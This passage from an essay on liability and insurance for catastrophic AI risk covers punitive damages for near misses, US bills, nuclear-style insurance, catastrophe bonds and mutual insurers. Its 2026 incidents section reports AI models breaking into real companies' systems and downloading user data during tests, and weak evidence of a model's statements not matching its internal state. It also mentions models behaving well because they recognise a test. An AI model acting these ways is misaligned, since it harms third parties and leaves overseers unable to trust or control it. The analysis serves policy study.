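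Weil responds by giving the elasticities a lot of weight, so that companies pay damages mainly for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the large risk. This helps when a near miss reaches court, but does nothing about near misses the company has prevented. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but lists both as ways the scheme could fail.

### Judges, juries and the signal to developers

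American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. Constitutional due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation, and in the drug trial they are 200 times the compensation. Weil argues that punitive damages exist mainly to deter conduct that compensation alone deters too little, and that this purpose doesn't require malice. Since courts are unlikely to agree, he relies on legislatures, whose statutes could also give companies the fair notice that due process requires. But legislatures that change tort law almost always make it harder to sue. Weil hopes that once politicians start to consider banning advanced AI, making companies pay for the harm they cause will look moderate.

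In almost every American state, relatives can sue for what they lost through a death, but nobody can sue for what the dead person lost. If courts applied this rule literally, a quick and painless extinction would produce no damages, because no relatives would be left to suffer. Weil doubts that a court would do so, but wants states to count the value of the victim's own life.

A jury then has to estimate a risk like the 0.2%, and experts for the two sides would disagree, perhaps by a factor of a hundred. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risk before an accident has given them any evidence. He says juries should ask what a reasonable developer would have believed when it released the system. He thinks their errors would not matter much if their estimates were right on average.

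That is too optimistic for a company that cannot pay the largest awards. Suppose the correct award is $20 billion, and juries are equally likely to award nothing or $40 billion. A company with $25 billion would pay only $12.5 billion on average, even though the average award is correct. Hanson meant his fixed formula to limit juries' discretion. Weil told AXRP that the formula was fairly arbitrary, because it weights all eight conditions equally and many of them are matters of degree. He would still accept a formula written into law if someone found a good one that juries could apply.

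Trout objects that damages of this kind would send developers "a very oblique and noisy signal", and that they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. He also expects harms that reliably accompany uninsurable risks to be hard to find. With a fee for each training run, the developer at least knows the price beforehand. Weil opposes such a tax, arguing that nobody can yet measure a system's danger before it has failed. Weil's insurance requirement is a better answer to Trout, because an insurer would turn the distant threat of a lawsuit into a premium that the developer must pay now. That premium would be a clear signal, but no more accurate than the insurer's guess about what juries will do.

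### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic examined four such incidents involving its own models. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet.

Two of Hanson's conditions clearly apply, because the models acted as agents and could do a wide range of tasks. Theft probably counts too, since one model downloaded a company's user data in bulk. Negligent monitoring is debatable, but Anthropic didn't discover one January incident until August. The other four conditions probably don't apply. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal the intrusions, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight, and nothing suggests the models were improving themselves. A plaintiff might still allege deception,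 because Anthropic found weak evidence that one model's statements did not always match its internal state. With $2 million of harm and the same *M* and *F* as before, liability would be $27 million if two conditions applied and $243 million if four did, so it depends heavily on the debatable ones.

Compensable harm fell mostly on the companies whose systems the models entered, which had to investigate and repair the damage, and on the users whose data the models took. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* mentions that OpenAI's agents also leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users. Some of these losses are hard to value. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that OpenAI's agents broke into in July, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and had not sued by late that month, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn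 for hacking it*. The harm was expensive even without a court case. In August, Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) put the cost to OpenAI in the millions.

Punitive damages would be difficult to win under present law. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" in a letter described in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Anthropic used the same word for its models' behaviour, but a court would ask whether the company itself was reckless.

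Under Weil's scheme, a jury would also have to decide how much worse things could have been. At $10 million per life, the punitive damages would be $82 million if the jury put the chance of extinction at one in a billion, and $82 billion if it put the chance at one in a million. The defence could point out that the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise, and the victims could reply that one model carried on despite considerable evidence that its targets were real. I don't see how a jury could choose between those numbers with any confidence.

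Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own records, eventually about 481 million transcripts, and then told the companies affected. A developer facing billions in punitive damages would have a reason not to search. Near-miss liability would therefore have to come with a duty to report incidents, with much heavier penalties for hiding them.

### US policy on AI liability

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better. On 9 October 2026, the administration's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify any consequences for failing to do so. In September, AI executives had signed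 a safety commitment that Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and there are few precedents for dividing the blame between a developer and a user. The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Victims would then have to prove negligence, though Calo thinks even negligence liability could push companies towards better testing. At a Senate hearing, another law professor, Paul Ohm, urged Congress to adopt strict liability and warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for people.

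Several bills would make it easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced another bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley had said that it would cover reckless design by developers and reckless use by customers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers.

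Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The duty could apply before an accident, but it would not make anyone pay for the risk that remains.

A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers of the most powerful AI strictly liable when they cause a catastrophe. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, says such harm could cost more than any insurer can cover, so the developer might be unable to pay. No bill in Congress is known to include punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen.

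Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and are preparing AI bills that cover company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They take control in January, but Trump could veto any bill they pass.

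## Insuring catastrophes short of extinction

Nobody can insure the world against extinction, but an insurer could cover an AI accident that does $10 billion of damage. With that much of its own money at stake, the insurer would have a reason to demand precautions. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) agree that extinction is uninsurable, but suggest that "covering risks correlated with extinction may help control them".

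Insuring smaller catastrophes could plausibly reduce the risk of extinction too, because some precautions help with both. Stopping hackers from stealing a model, or being able to shut it down quickly when it misbehaves, makes both an expensive accident and a permanent loss of control less likely. But an insurer has a financial interest only in losses it would have to pay for. If a policy covers $10 billion, a precaution that cuts the chance of a full claim by 0.1 percentage points saves the insurer $10 million on average. Cutting the risk of extinction saves it nothing, so it would ask for a precaution against extinction only if the precaution also prevented smaller accidents.

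### What insurers cover now

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the real figure was much lower. Ordinary lawsuits can already cost more than that. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit.

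Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). In it, the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

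The warning describes the pressure an insurer would have to overcome, though it is not a forecast. Companies list risks generously in a prospectus because shareholders can sue over what they leave out. Anthropic also warned that delaying a model for more safety tests could hurt its competitive position.

Many insurers are moving away from covering AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, based mainly on insurers' public statements. Some insurers cover particular faults, such as a model inventing facts or becoming less accurate over time, while others exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has written clauses that exclude harm "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" from general liability policies.

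Trout and colleagues say that in March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents still came from older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. An insurer that doesn't know it is covering AI can't charge for the risk or ask for precautions.

Insurers particularly fear a single fault that hits thousands of customers at once, because three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb one customer's very large loss but could not easily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. A $30 billion payout would cover 3% of the $1 trillion catastrophe in Weil's drug-trial example.

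Insurers can also withdraw after a large loss. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they excluded terrorism from so many policies that airlines could not fly and builders could not meet the terms of their loans until the government stepped in. If AI insurers did the same, developers would have to stop work where the law requires cover, but elsewhere they could carry on uninsured, with no insurer to demand precautions.

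### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power, because electric utilities refused to build plants until Congress limited what an accident could cost them, which it did in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a plant must now buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to a fixed amount per reactor. Trout and colleagues put this industry pool at about $13 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised that amount to about $158 million per reactor in 2023, so some 95 reactors would now provide about $15 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and the law leaves the rest to the government.

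*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed copying much of this scheme for AI. A developer would be strictly liable for harm from any event that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims could sue only the developer, not the businesses that used its model, so insurers would face fewer lawsuits. The developer would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap its liability.

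Trout argues for compulsory insurance partly because the developers that most underestimate the danger may be the most successful in a race, since they spend less time and money on safety. Even if such a company ignores a disaster it considers unlikely, it has to take account of a premium due this year.

The cap is the most disputed part. Weil replied that it frees developers from the risk that matters, the part too large for them or their insurers to pay. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, so a cap well above its assets, backed by compulsory insurance, makes it pay more than it otherwise would. Trout also suggested that raising the cap far above a figure such as $200 billion would lead developers to do less work but not to take more care.

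The size of the cap can decide whether the company with $10 billion in assets and a 1% risk of doing $1 trillion of damage goes ahead with its project. A fair premium for $200 billion of cover would be $2 billion, more than the $1 billion profit it expects, so it would abandon the project, just as it would if it had to insure the full $1 trillion. But if private insurers could offer only $30 billion of cover, the premium would be $300 million and the company would go ahead. A cap of $200 billion therefore needs a government or some other large backer behind the insurance.

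For a company that already owns more than $200 billion, the same cap would cancel liability that it could have paid. Weil also has a good answer to Trout's point about activity. If a project isn't worth its danger to other people, the law should discourage it.

A cap would also limit Weil's damages for near misses. A cap as low as the nuclear industry's would cut the $20 billion award in the drug-trial example by about a quarter. Trout's scheme covers events that nearly became catastrophes, but the developer pays only for the harm those events caused. For dangers that nobody can insure, Trout relies on the separate government fee for each training run.

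A deeper problem with the nuclear comparison is that insurance can increase the total risk by encouraging more activity. The Price-Anderson Act was meant to make nuclear power possible, and it succeeded. Supporters of AI insurance also promise that it will help businesses adopt AI faster. Insurance reduces the total risk only if the extra care outweighs the extra activity. If insurers' requirements halved the risk of each project but cover allowed three times as many projects to go ahead, the total risk would rise by about half.

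### Catastrophe bonds

Developers might raise more money from investors than from insurers. Investors who buy a catastrophe bond earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them interest every year. After a catastrophe, the company would use the money to pay for the damage.

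AI Frontiers assumes that investors should expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Because nobody can estimate that loss well, they would also demand a reward of four to six times as much, or 8% to 12%, which brings the yearly cost to between 10% and 14% of the sum insured. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support between about $350 million and $500 million of cover, at most 0.05% of a $1 trillion loss. The proposal's hope is that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would still cover at most 0.5% of such a loss.

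The proposal uses interest rates to encourage safety. Independent assessors would score each developer, and those with better scores would pay less. But on $100 million of cover, a drop in the rate from 14% to 10% would save a developer only $4 million a year. AI Frontiers says that leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so the saving would hardly change their plans. The audits that investors would require might matter more, because they would make developers reveal how they manage dangerous models.

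The bond also has to specify what counts as a catastrophe. It could pay when a court awards damages, which would be accurate, but victims could wait years for their money. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI gaining unauthorized access to resources above some threshold, would be quicker, but it is hard to choose an event that reliably indicates a disaster. The bond could also pay once AI losses across the whole industry passed a fixed total. That would avoid arguments about who was to blame, but a careless developer would share the cost of its failures with its rivals. The proposal suggests combining these triggers, so that a technical failure would freeze the money and a court would later release it.

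None of these rules could trigger a useful payment for extinction. No court would sit, and nobody would add up the losses. A sensor might detect an AI seizing resources shortly before, but no one would be left to use the money. The interest rate, like an insurance premium, would therefore leave out the risk of extinction, even if it accurately reflected the risk of smaller disasters.

A measurable trigger could still help if it detected a dangerous failure before anyone was hurt. But a developer covered by the bond may take less care. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and it does not arise with hurricanes. The safety scores would have to be good enough to overcome it, and at these prices they offer a weak incentive.

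AI Frontiers adds that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors couldn't understand the bonds. Trout and colleagues think that developers know so much more than outsiders that bonds cannot replace careful inspection. Investors might also avoid the bonds because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares too.

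### A mutual insurer for AI developers

A mutual insurer belongs to the firms it covers, which share one another's losses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argued that a mutual would be the best way to insure the few companies that build the most advanced AI. Ordinary insurers compete for customers and may lose them if they demand too much of them. A single mutual for the whole industry would not run this risk, and it could also pay for shared safety research.

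In September 2026, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist developed the idea in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. The mutual would set safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool their research. Dattani, Trout and Kvist consider courts a poor substitute because most cases end in settlements written by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

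Suppose five developers share losses equally and one causes a $10 billion accident. The developer at fault pays only $2 billion, so it has less reason to be careful. But the other four also pay $2 billion each, so they have a strong reason to watch it. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how much the developers can see of one another's work and whether they can punish a member that ignores them. AI companies guard their methods from one another, though, and a company might use a safety review to slow down a rival.

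Trout doubts that developers would form such a mutual without a law requiring catastrophe cover, and thinks the law should be narrow. Companies could meet a broad requirement to carry AI insurance by buying ordinary policies that cover routine claims and exclude catastrophes. Insurers are also less useful for routine claims, because customers can leave a company that sells them a bad product, an option that strangers harmed in a catastrophe don't have. Trout would therefore apply the law to the major developers and have it cover only the disasters that ordinary policies leave out. The law would also forbid a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would then be insuring itself.

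Trout, Kvist and Dattani work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could gain from a law requiring more companies to buy it. Trout says the company did not fund the 2025 paper. The conflict of interest is still a good reason to look closely at how insurers have behaved elsewhere.

Of all these plans, the mutual has the best chance of reducing the risk of extinction, because its inspectors would study how a developer might lose control of a model. But their time would be limited, and the mutual would save more money if they helped prevent a likely $10 billion cyberattack than if they studied a remote scenario in which everyone dies. A law could require them to study both, but that duty would come from the government, not the insurance.

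### Have insurers made other industries safer?

Supporters can point to past cases in which insurance seems to have improved safety. American insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire risk. Insurers also shared malpractice claims with researchers studying anaesthesia accidents, who used them to develop safer practices. Workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after states required employers to insure their workers, though better machinery also contributed.

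The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, however, argued in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that insurance had failed to improve companies' cybersecurity and that lawmakers should not expect it to do better with AI. Trout acknowledges that critics have found many such failures. Insurers have underpriced policies to win customers and have failed to work together. Some have even encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information to make themselves harder to sue.

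AI is more like cybersecurity than electrical fires in how quickly the risk changes. Insurers could learn from thousands of similar fires, but computer attacks keep changing and can hit many companies at once. AI changes even faster. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks AI agents can finish alone has been doubling about every four months, so past insurance claims soon become a poor guide to future losses. They want insurers to test the systems directly and repeatedly instead of relying on yearly questionnaires. This is sensible, but it requires tests that can detect a dangerous model, even one that behaves well because it recognises the test.

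Criminals cause most computer attacks, and Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle to control them. Insurers would have the same trouble with a terrorist who used AI to make a biological weapon. An AI that escaped its developer's control would be more like a reactor accident, because the developer runs the dangerous system and an inspector can visit it. The failures of cyber insurance are therefore stronger evidence against covering misuse than against covering loss of control.

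The best evidence for a mutual comes from the nuclear industry. Members of its mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored repeated warnings, the institute took the matter to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. But Trout attributes the institute's success partly to the constant threat of government action, so insurance doesn't fully explain it. The industry also founded the institute only in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, although nuclear insurance had been compulsory for 22 years.
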